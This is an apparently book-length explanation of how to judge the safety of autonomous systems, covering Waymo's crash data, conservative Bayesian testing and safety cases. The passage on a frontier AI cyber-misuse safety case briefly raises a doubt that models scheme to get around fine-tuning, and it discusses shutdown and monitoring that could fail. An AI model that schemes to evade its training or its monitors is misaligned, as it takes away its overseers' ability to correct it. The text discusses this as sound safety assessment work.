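Driverless taxis have better records than most AI systems. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes how far its crashes fall below a human benchmark, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The counts in this table are calculated from those two figures. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events, which ignores the much smaller uncertainty in the benchmark.

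| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about 1.9 such crashes over the miles it drove there. Human drivers would have about a 15% chance of no serious-injury crashes over the same distance.

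#### The benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly within a city. It counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile, which allows a fair comparison with a single Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

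Police never hear about many human crashes. Waymo increases the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk and tired drivers, so a 95% reduction compared with the average driver does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive one. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison.

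#### Who did the counting

Waymo employees designed this analysis and co-wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind it. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes its data for others to check, and federal rules require it to report crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 64 crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate for these crashes and 81% below it for injury crashes. For all the crashes counted, its rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it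 was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and other companies do not release theirs.

The 95% reduction is based on a count of only three serious crashes, so a few missing cases would change it. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report classes someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and marks the case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in June 2026, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If three such cases were missing from the count, the reduction would be 90%. The difference from human drivers could plausibly be due to chance only if more than 40 were missing.

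A small count also gives little information about how the cars fail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own errors mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The human data exclude such crashes too, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out a kind of harm that a very cautious car may be especially likely to cause.

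#### What the critics dispute

Several researchers told Zipper that Waymo had not shown its cars to be safer than human drivers. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag crashes is similar to the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

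Liu objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark addresses part of this objection, but the results still cannot support claims about driving on freeways or in snow.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants Waymo to disclose how much its remote staff help the cars. An outside auditor found that the remote assistance met industry standards, but that finding does not show how often the cars need it. The crash figures are valid for cars with that help, so they may not hold if Waymo reduces its remote staff.

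Software updates are a harder problem for Waymo, because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo says that it tests each major update before release, and that splitting the mileage by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are reasonable. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's development process has produced safe cars so far, but weaker evidence about the safety of future versions.

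### Why 275 million miles does not settle the fatality question

Waymo's cars had been in at least three fatal crashes by August 2026. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes one in January 2025, when a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the third, in which an SUV threw a pedestrian into the side of an empty Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. That crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's data.

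Under Waymo's definition, the first two crashes should be among its three crashes involving a serious injury or death. Serious injuries normally outnumber deaths on the road, so two deaths in three crashes is surprising. It may be chance, or some serious injuries may be missing from the count.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by the two deaths known at the time. The result, one death per 64 million miles, was worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. If there were no further deaths by June 2026, the same calculation gives one per 136 million miles, which is better than average. The conclusion is not firm, because additional miles without another death can reverse it. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's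 counts every death in a crash that involved one of its cars.

In the spring of 2026 Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month, so it would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July. But that figure applies only if nobody has died. The same formula requires about 580 million miles with two deaths and about 710 million with three. The comparison could exclude deaths that Waymo did not cause only if the human benchmark also excluded drivers who were not to blame, and the national rate includes them. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where the risk differs from that on the city streets in Waymo's data.

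Even a successful test would show only that Waymo's cars were no deadlier than the average driver. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo's fleet is growing, but at its spring 2026 pace it would need more than eight years to reach that total, and by then the cars would be running very different software.

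## Combining prior judgement with test results

The calculations behind the 30,000 clean encounters that the lookout needs, and behind RAND's 275 million miles, leave out what engineers know about a system before the test starts. An assessor can include that knowledge by using Bayesian inference. The assessor describes it with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior.

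The earlier example of the 1,000 submitted lookouts worked this way. A clean run raised the probability that a lookout was good from 1% to about 13%. If 90% of the lookouts had been good at the start, the same run would have raised it to more than 99%.

### A beta prior for the lookout

Assessors rarely have a count of good and bad lookouts, so they usually draw a smooth curve over all possible miss rates. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose height at a miss rate *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1). They choose *a* and *b* to suit their prior knowledge. If the miss rate is *x*, the probability of a particular record with *k* misses in *n* encounters is *x*^*k* × (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *k*). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions, so it is another beta curve, with the *k* misses added to *a* and the *n* − *k* clean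 encounters added to *b*.

Suppose the analyst chooses *a* = 1 and *b* = 9,999, and the forty officers' trial then covers 8,000 encounters.

| Evidence | *a* | *b* | Average miss rate | Probability that the lookout meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1 | 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| No misses in 8,000 | 1 | 17,999 | 1 in 18,000 | 83% |
| One miss in 8,000 | 2 | 17,998 | 1 in 9,000 | 54% |

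Reaching 95% would take 19,957 clean encounters, about 10,000 fewer than the classical test. The prior therefore replaces about 10,000 clean encounters that would otherwise have to be observed.

### What the curve adds

The analyst may have had grounds for only one feature of this curve, the 63% probability of meeting the bound. The rest came from a convenient formula. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody has justified. These may do no harm when a test produces many failures, because the data outweigh them. When there are few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

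Suppose a colleague agrees on the 63% but thinks the lookout misses either 1 hazard in 10,100 or 1 in 9,900. No practical test could distinguish these two rates. The 19,957 clean encounters that raise the analyst's confidence to 95% would raise the colleague's only to 64%.

Even a prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered safety software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and looked for the least favourable prior that matched them. That prior required between 39,000 and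 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the ranges. The flat prior's shape within those ranges, which no evidence supported, had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths. When testing included nine failures, the least favourable prior still required more than five times as many demands as the flat prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to do without the full curve. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for driverless cars, the assessor states only two things:

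- a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, an engineering goal stricter than the required bound *p*
- a floor, the lowest failure rate that anyone could credibly claim with current technology.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The assessor uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*. Zhao and colleagues find this prior in three steps.

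1. They divide the possible failure rates into three ranges: up to ε, between ε and *p*, and above *p*. Within each range, a single well-chosen point can stand in for the whole curve without changing the answer.
2. They empty the middle range. A lookout there would meet the bound, but the assessor has stated no confidence in that range, so a sceptic can move all its probability above *p*.
3. They slide the two remaining points to their least favourable positions. After a clean test, the good point sits at ε, because a lookout that only just meets the goal is the good lookout least likely to have a clean run. The bad point sits just above *p*, because a lookout that only just fails the bound is the bad one most likely to have a clean run.

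After *n* failure-free encounters, the confidence that the lookout meets the bound is at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

For the lookout, *p* is 1 in 10,000, and we take the engineering goal ε to be 1 in 100,000. The calculation is easier in odds. Each clean encounter multiplies the odds in the lookout's favour by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1.

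| θ | Starting odds | Increase needed | Clean encounters for 95% | Confidence after 8,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.11 times | 8,300 | 95% (just under) |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 19 times | 32,700 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 57,100 | 19% |

The number of encounters is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of 1.00009. With θ = 0.9, for example, the number is 8,300. A lookout at the goal has a 92% chance of getting through that many encounters without a failure, and one just above the bound has a 44% chance. The ratio of these chances is 2.11, which is the increase the assessor needs.

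The method requires less testing than the classical test only if θ is above about 0.56. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars, with a goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. Showing that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers would take 69 million miles without a death if θ was 0.9 and 476 million if it was 0.1, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million.

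The method also cannot support a bound stricter than ε, however much clean testing is done, because the assessor has stated no confidence in anything better. Bounds only slightly looser than ε require a lot of testing. To claim that the lookout misses at most 1 hazard in 90,000, the assessor would need about 672,000 clean encounters with θ = 0.9, compared with 270,000 for the classical test.

### After one miss

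The floor has no effect on the result unless the lookout misses a hazard, and then the effect is large. For example, if θ is 0.9, the floor is 1 in a million, and the lookout misses one hazard in 8,300 encounters, confidence that the lookout meets the bound falls from 95% to about 17%.

The fall is so steep because the least favourable prior has changed. The good lookout least likely to miss exactly once in 8,300 encounters is now the best one, at the floor, with only a 0.8% chance. The bad lookout most likely to do so misses 1 hazard in 8,300 on average, and its chance is 37%. The single miss is therefore about 45 times as likely with the bad lookout. Dividing the starting odds of 9 to 1 by 45 gives 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%.

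The 17% means that the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with a prior that gives that figure. The assessor does not have to believe that prior, in which the lookout is either superb or slightly inadequate. An assessor who could defend a floor of 1 in 200,000 would have 49% confidence after the same miss, and one who could defend only 1 in 10 million would have 2%. Because confidence depends so heavily on the floor, assessors should settle it before the test, when nobody knows which value would suit them.

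Confidence in the lookout would return to 95% after 54,000 encounters in total with only that one miss, assuming a floor of 1 in a million. By the same formula, a single death would raise the driverless cars' requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, using the floor of one death in 10^15 miles that Zhao and colleagues assumed.

### What can justify θ

The method removes the invented curve, but the assessor must still choose θ, which now determines most of the answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved as good as intended over long service. Suppose the lookout's developer has put 20 earlier alarms through the same process, and fleet records show that 18 of them met the goal of 1 in 100,000. That suggests θ = 0.9. But a process that succeeds only 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing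 at least 18 successes in 20. With θ = 0.72, the lookout would need about 22,000 clean encounters instead of 8,300. If the earlier alarms did not use neural networks, even 0.72 may be too high.

Confidence can also come from a backup that is simple enough to verify. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues rely heavily on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and have a limited function, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. On the ship, a radar alarm with a fixed distance threshold could support a high θ for large vessels, but it would add no confidence for a half-sunken container that returns no echo.

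In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) add robustness analyses and independent test results to the list of evidence, and recommend formal elicitation to turn this evidence into a probability. They accept that the same evidence may support several values of θ, in which case the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. They suggest using measured performance to set the floor. For instance, a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets found that detection errors persisted, which is a reason to rule out a perfect detector.

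The amount of testing the lookout needs can depend heavily on how the assessor uses the expert panel's judgements. The captain and the radar engineer each gave only a 5% probability to a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, so weighting the experts by performance gives θ = 0.05 and a test of about 65,000 clean encounters. Weighting them equally gives θ = 0.35 and a test of about 40,000. The vision researcher, whose seed answers were the worst calibrated, gave 95%, and an assessor who adopted that figure would need no test. Because a high θ can replace the test, it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test would.

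### Why liking the lookout cannot set θ

The forty officers' average trust score of 5.8 out of 7 is a poor basis for a prior, because a friendlier alert sound could raise it without making the lookout more reliable. Dividing the score by 7 gives 0.83, and with θ = 0.83 the lookout would need about 15,000 clean encounters, less than half as many as with θ = 0.5.

θ is an estimate of fact, whereas the trust score records an attitude. The decision analyst Simon French, in *Why preference elicitation is not expert judgement*, likewise separates science from values. Both have a place in a Bayesian analysis. According to *Whose Judgement?*, analysts model uncertainties with subjective probabilities and preferences with utilities, which are numbers for how much people want or fear each outcome. The officers' wishes can therefore bear on how strict the bound should be, or on whether an easier watch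 is worth its cost, but not on the probability that the lookout meets the bound.

The officers' experience, however, is evidence. An officer's 200 encounters without a failure hardly change the odds. But if several officers report that low sun blinds the port camera, and the recordings confirm it, the assessors have a good reason to lower θ before the test begins.

### Double counting and shared evidence

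A prior should contain only what people knew before the test. Suppose the assessors start with θ = 0.5, and the trial's 8,000 clean encounters raise their confidence to 67%. If they then use 67% as their prior and update on the same 8,000 encounters, they count the same evidence twice and get 81%. In practice the repetition is harder to spot. An expert may have read the trial report before giving an estimate, or the developer may have built the simulator from the trial's recordings. A reviewer could catch the first problem with a dated list of what each expert had seen, and the second with records of where the simulation data came from.

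Separate pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. Suppose the assessors start at even odds that the lookout meets its goal, and that a simulation study and a design review would each triple those odds on its own. If the two are independent, the odds become 9 to 1 and θ is 0.9. If the reviewers relied only on the simulation, the odds are 3 to 1 and θ is 0.75, and the test needs 20,500 clean encounters instead of 8,300.

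Dependence between the encounters can be a more serious problem. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper compares the usual model, in which results are independent, with one in which a success can make another more likely, as when a ship has a week of calm, clear weather. Under the second model, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that conditions have been easy and have not changed. The two models agree for longer when the assessor has stronger grounds for assuming independence.

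### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Software updates create a related problem, because the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues add a number φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose version 3.1 of the lookout has completed 8,300 clean encounters with θ = 0.9, and the developer releases version 3.2.

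| φ | Further clean encounters needed for version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2,400 |
| 0.8 | 21,800 |

With φ = 0.8, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor has stated only 80% confidence that version 3.2 is no worse than version 3.1, and no direct confidence that it meets the engineering goal. If evidence supports θ = 0.9 for version 3.2 itself, testing it from scratch would be quicker. More data about the old version can even be counterproductive. After an extremely long run without failures, version 3.1 looks so good that "no worse than version 3.1" becomes a demanding claim, and the assessor's 20% doubt about it matters more.

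### Should a prior shorten road tests?

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the road testing of assisted driving systems such as automatic emergency braking. The international standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, allows developers to do less test driving if they have "expert knowledge with similar systems". A Bayesian prior is the natural way to represent such knowledge.

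The team concluded that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing. The mathematics is sound and well documented, they found, but there is no standard method for converting expert opinion or experience with earlier vehicles into a prior without adding uncertainty that nobody can measure. Small changes in software can also alter a system's behaviour so much that earlier experience no longer applies. They recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted method.

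For the lookout, a flat prior requires 29,955 clean encounters, one fewer than the classical test. The flat prior is not neutral in every sense, since it gives the lookout a 50% chance of missing more than half of all hazards. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also regard as uninformative, puts more weight near zero and requires only about 19,200 clean encounters. An assessor could therefore cut the test by about a third by switching from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior, which shows why the team is wary.

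The team acknowledges that the review's ratings are subjective. Still, Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the work and some of its employees co-wrote it, so a recommendation against easy savings carries some weight. Conservative Bayesian inference answers part of the objection by removing the effect of the curve's shape, but it does not supply the missing method for setting θ. For the lookout, 30,000 clean encounters is a sensible default, and anyone who proposes 8,300 should have to show the track record that supports θ = 0.9.

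### Caution that produces optimism

Assessors sometimes choose a prior that looks pessimistic in order to be safe. Zhao and colleagues warn that the same prior can be the worst case for one question and too favourable for another.

Suppose the lookout has 100 clean encounters, θ is 0.9, and the assessor chooses the prior that makes the expected miss rate as high as possible. That prior places the remaining 10% of probability on a lookout that misses about 1 hazard in 97. It is less cautious than it looks, because 100 clean encounters are strong evidence against such a poor lookout. Confidence that the real one meets the bound therefore rises from 90% to 96%, and the assessor would approve it after a day or two of fleet data. The correct worst case for confidence in the bound places the 10% on a miss rate just above 1 in 10,000. A hundred encounters can hardly detect so small an excess, so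 confidence stays at 90%.

Restarting a test after a repair can mislead in a similar way. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites a proof by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair achieved nothing than to discard the earlier successes and start again, although starting again seems strict. In the example with the flat prior, a full record with one failure requires 9,229 demands. A tester who starts again needs only 4,602 more after the failure, so the total is at most 9,204, reached if the failure came on the last demand of the first test.

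Vague failure records can also mislead assessors. A log might show that a car's safety monitor made an error without showing whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that applying the conservative method to the bare count of errors can give far too much confidence. In one of their illustrations, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion successes. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who does not. A good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so a single instance is strong evidence that the monitor is not good, and an assessor who does not know the type cannot take this into account. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible mix of error types and using the lowest figure.

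### Disengagements as recorded judgements

Disengagement reports are an appealing source for a prior on the reliability of driverless cars, because disengagements are much more common than crashes and their rate has often fallen over time. Some disengagements start when the car detects a fault and hands over control. In the others, a test driver decides to take over, so the record depends on the driver's judgement of the situation as well as on what the car did.

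Drivers may take over unnecessarily because the ride is uncomfortable or because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar junction. They may also fail to notice a danger that the car avoids only by luck. A safe outcome after a takeover does not show whether the takeover was necessary, since nobody saw what the car would have done. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct the scene and simulate it without the intervention, and the answer depends on their model of how other road users would have reacted.

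Zhao and colleagues point out that better automation is also likely to increase drivers' trust and reduce their awareness of the situation, making them less likely to step in when they should. The invented figures below illustrate this effect over two periods of testing.

| Per 10,000 miles | Early tests | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the car | 10 | 6 |
| Dangerous errors that the driver catches | 9 | 3 |
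| Unnecessary takeovers | 11 | 2 |
| Disengagements reported | 20 | 5 |
| Dangerous errors that nobody catches | 1 | 3 |

Disengagements fall by 75% and the car improves, but three times as many dangerous errors go uncorrected. A company could also improve its disengagement figure by telling its drivers to intervene less.

Even a perfectly accurate downward trend in failures would be weak support for a claim that the current version is safe, because the trend describes past versions and the latest update may have made things worse. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure came earlier than expected. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They found that the models could help a company plan its tests, but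 did not treat the forecasts as evidence of safety.

The 2020 paper leaves open using such a forecast to set θ. Analysts would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers and add the dangers that drivers missed. They would also have to show that the model had been right about 99% of the time when it stated 99% confidence, which researchers have rarely checked.

California has since stopped collecting the reports. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its statement of reasons, the DMV said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because it included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to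 stop the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. This should remove many unnecessary takeovers from the count, but it will still not include dangers that neither the car nor the driver notices.

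## Doubts and operator reports in a safety case

The assessors may now have a probability that the lookout meets the required bound, but it omits some of what they know. Crews turn early near one fishing ground, low sun blinds the port camera, and nobody has tested what happens when the alert speaker breaks. Engineers gather such information in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

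### A small case for the lookout

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect them. Most arguments hold only under certain conditions, which the writers should state as side-claims so that other people can question them. The lookout's top claim might be that it is acceptably safe as an aid to the officer on watch on the company's North Sea routes. Three narrower claims support it:

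- The lookout misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000 encounters. The evidence is a test of 30,000 encounters without a miss. The side-claim is that the test had the same mix of weather and traffic as the routes.
- An officer who hears an alert has time to act on it. The evidence is a set of bridge trials with six minutes' warning. The side-claim is that crews in service are as rested and well trained as those in the trials.
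- If the lookout goes blank, an alarm sounds and the officer takes over. The evidence is a series of tests in which engineers cut the power and the camera feeds. The side-claim is that the officer has kept enough of a watch to take over.

Inferring the top claim from these three requires a side-claim that they cover every way the lookout could contribute to a collision. That side-claim is false, because a lookout that sounded alerts constantly could satisfy all three. The case therefore needs a fourth claim about false alarms.

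### Soundness and the weight of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), their paper on the method, argues that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. Assessors check the reasoning first, then look for doubts, and only then consider whether a probability would help.

The reasoning in a safety case is sound if each broader claim must be true whenever its narrower claims and side-claim are true. Evidence is never certain, so assessors set a threshold for its weight and treat a claim as true once the evidence passes it. One measure of weight is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A lookout with a tenth of the claimed maximum miss rate has a 74% chance of completing 30,000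 encounters without a miss, while one at the maximum has a 5% chance, so the ratio is about 15. If 90% of officers would call the lookout satisfactory whether it missed 1 hazard in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the ratio for a satisfaction survey is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The survey then has no weight for this claim, however many officers reply.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken the case for a claim if it proved correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a dozen misses in the trial. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a finding that the recordings reveal only half the misses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support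 the claim, as when all the tests took place in summer but the claim includes winter.

While a defeater is open, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim it attacks, and every claim above that one, as unsupported. Assessors can close the defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument. They may accept a remaining doubt, called a residual doubt, only after showing that its risk is negligible.

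*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt", which grows as doubts are removed. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether closing a defeater should raise confidence or merely restore it. The answer probably depends on how the assessors close it. If they doubt the lookout's performance in low sun and it then does well in a test, they have new evidence that can raise their confidence, but if they find that the doubt came from misreading a log, they only regain the confidence they had before.

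Barrett and colleagues recommend having people from elsewhere in the company, and then people from outside it, challenge the safety case, because its developers want it to succeed. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

### A safety case for cyber misuse

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that releasing an AI model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument is mainly that the model lacks the ability to help attackers. Nobody can test for types of attack that do not exist yet, so the developer relies on noticing new ones and taking the model offline.

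The team worked out this part in detail, with invented evidence. The claim is that the developer needs at most seven days: one to detect a new type of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each step has its own evidence and side-claim, and a further side-claim is that the steps follow each other without delay. The team also raised two defeaters, that past attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks and that executives under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure.

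To accept slow detection as a residual doubt, assessors would have to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined. The team found no method for this in Assurance 2.0 and suggested relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

#### A Delphi panel of language models

The team used a version of the Delphi method to put probabilities on such doubts. All 50 "experts" were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. They answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their probabilities fell below 10 percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the team gave more weight to experts whose answers changed little between rounds.

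The team first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, although the humans could use more recent news. Panel members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

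The panel then judged eight defeaters from the published template for the cyber-misuse case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19%. Ten repeat runs produced similar figures.

Repeatability is useful to an outside reviewer, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. Calibrated answers can also be uninformative. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a panel that answered 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have shown which events were more likely. The narrow range for seven quite different defeaters suggests a similar weakness. Some of the defeaters are also too vague to check, such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring."

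### Why seven components need 99.3% each

Suppose a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and is equally confident, with probability *p*, in each of the seven components. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

*p*^7 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

The other rule adds up the doubts. The doubt about each component is 1 − *p*, and the total must not exceed 5%:

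7(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

Both rules require about 99.3% confidence. The team's illustrative figures range from 60% to 90%, and multiplying them gives 17%. The corresponding doubts add up to 150%, so the second rule guarantees no minimum level of confidence.

Barrett and colleagues say both rules assume independence, but adding doubts does not require it. If two doubts overlap, the sum counts the overlap twice, which only makes the result more cautious. The table shows how much dependence can matter.

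| How the components are related | Overall confidence with 95% in each | Overall confidence with 99.3% in each |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (add the doubts) | At least 65% | At least 95% |
| Independent (multiply) | 70% | 95% |
| All true or all false together | 95% | 99.3% |

Shared causes therefore help when every component must hold, but hurt when one component is a backup for another. The three steps in the cyber case might share a budget and a team, so they probably fall between the last two rows. Slack would also help, since a quick revision of the safety case could make up for slow detection.

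Alternative lines of argument can reduce the confidence that each line must provide. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the two rules for general use because the rules largely ignore why an argument has several parts. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts about each. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis (checking code without running it), the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. In the cyber case, two independent lines giving about 91.5% confidence each would raise confidence in a component to 99.3%.

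The benefit disappears if the two lines share the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the combined confidence by confidence in the side-claim that the lines are diverse and independent. If confidence in the side-claim is 90%, the overall figure is 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because the tests are no worse if the static analysis adds nothing. Their lower bound for overlapping lines, the higher of the two confidences, gives a more sensible 95%.

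Even with better rules, someone has to justify the 99.3%. To show with 95% confidence that such judgements are right 99.3% of the time, an assessor would need about 410 of them in a row without an error. The language-model panel counted as agreeing when its answers had a standard deviation just under 10 points, which is far too coarse to separate 99.3% from 95%. The two original rules also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not as absolute measures of confidence. Practitioners also seem sceptical. Of the 19 whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

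### Belief functions on the same example

A probability of 60% for timely detection implies a 40% probability that detection will be late, even if the assessors have no data. Belief functions, from Dempster-Shafer theory, separate ignorance from disbelief by letting the assessor divide 100% among "true", "false" and "don't know".

If a quarter of the doubt about each component in the team's illustrative figures comes from evidence against it and the rest from missing evidence, timely detection has 60% support, 10% against it and 30% undecided. If the components are independent, multiplying their support gives 17%. Adding each component's undecided share to its support before multiplying gives 68%. The seven-day claim therefore has a range of 17% to 68%, whereas the product rule gave only 17%.

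The range is more useful for deciding what to do next. A wide range is a reason to collect evidence, while a narrow range at the bottom of the scale is a reason to redesign the system. But 95% support for the whole claim still requires 99.3% support for each component, and the split between ignorance and disbelief is another subjective judgement.

### Where officers' judgements enter the case

Officers' statements can do several jobs in the lookout's case, depending on which claim they bear on.

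| What an officer reports | Its use in the safety case | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| "It missed a buoy at 04:10 on Tuesday." | Incident data | Check the recording and count the miss |
| "Low sun blinds the port camera." | A defeater for the miss-rate claim | Test the lookout in low sun |
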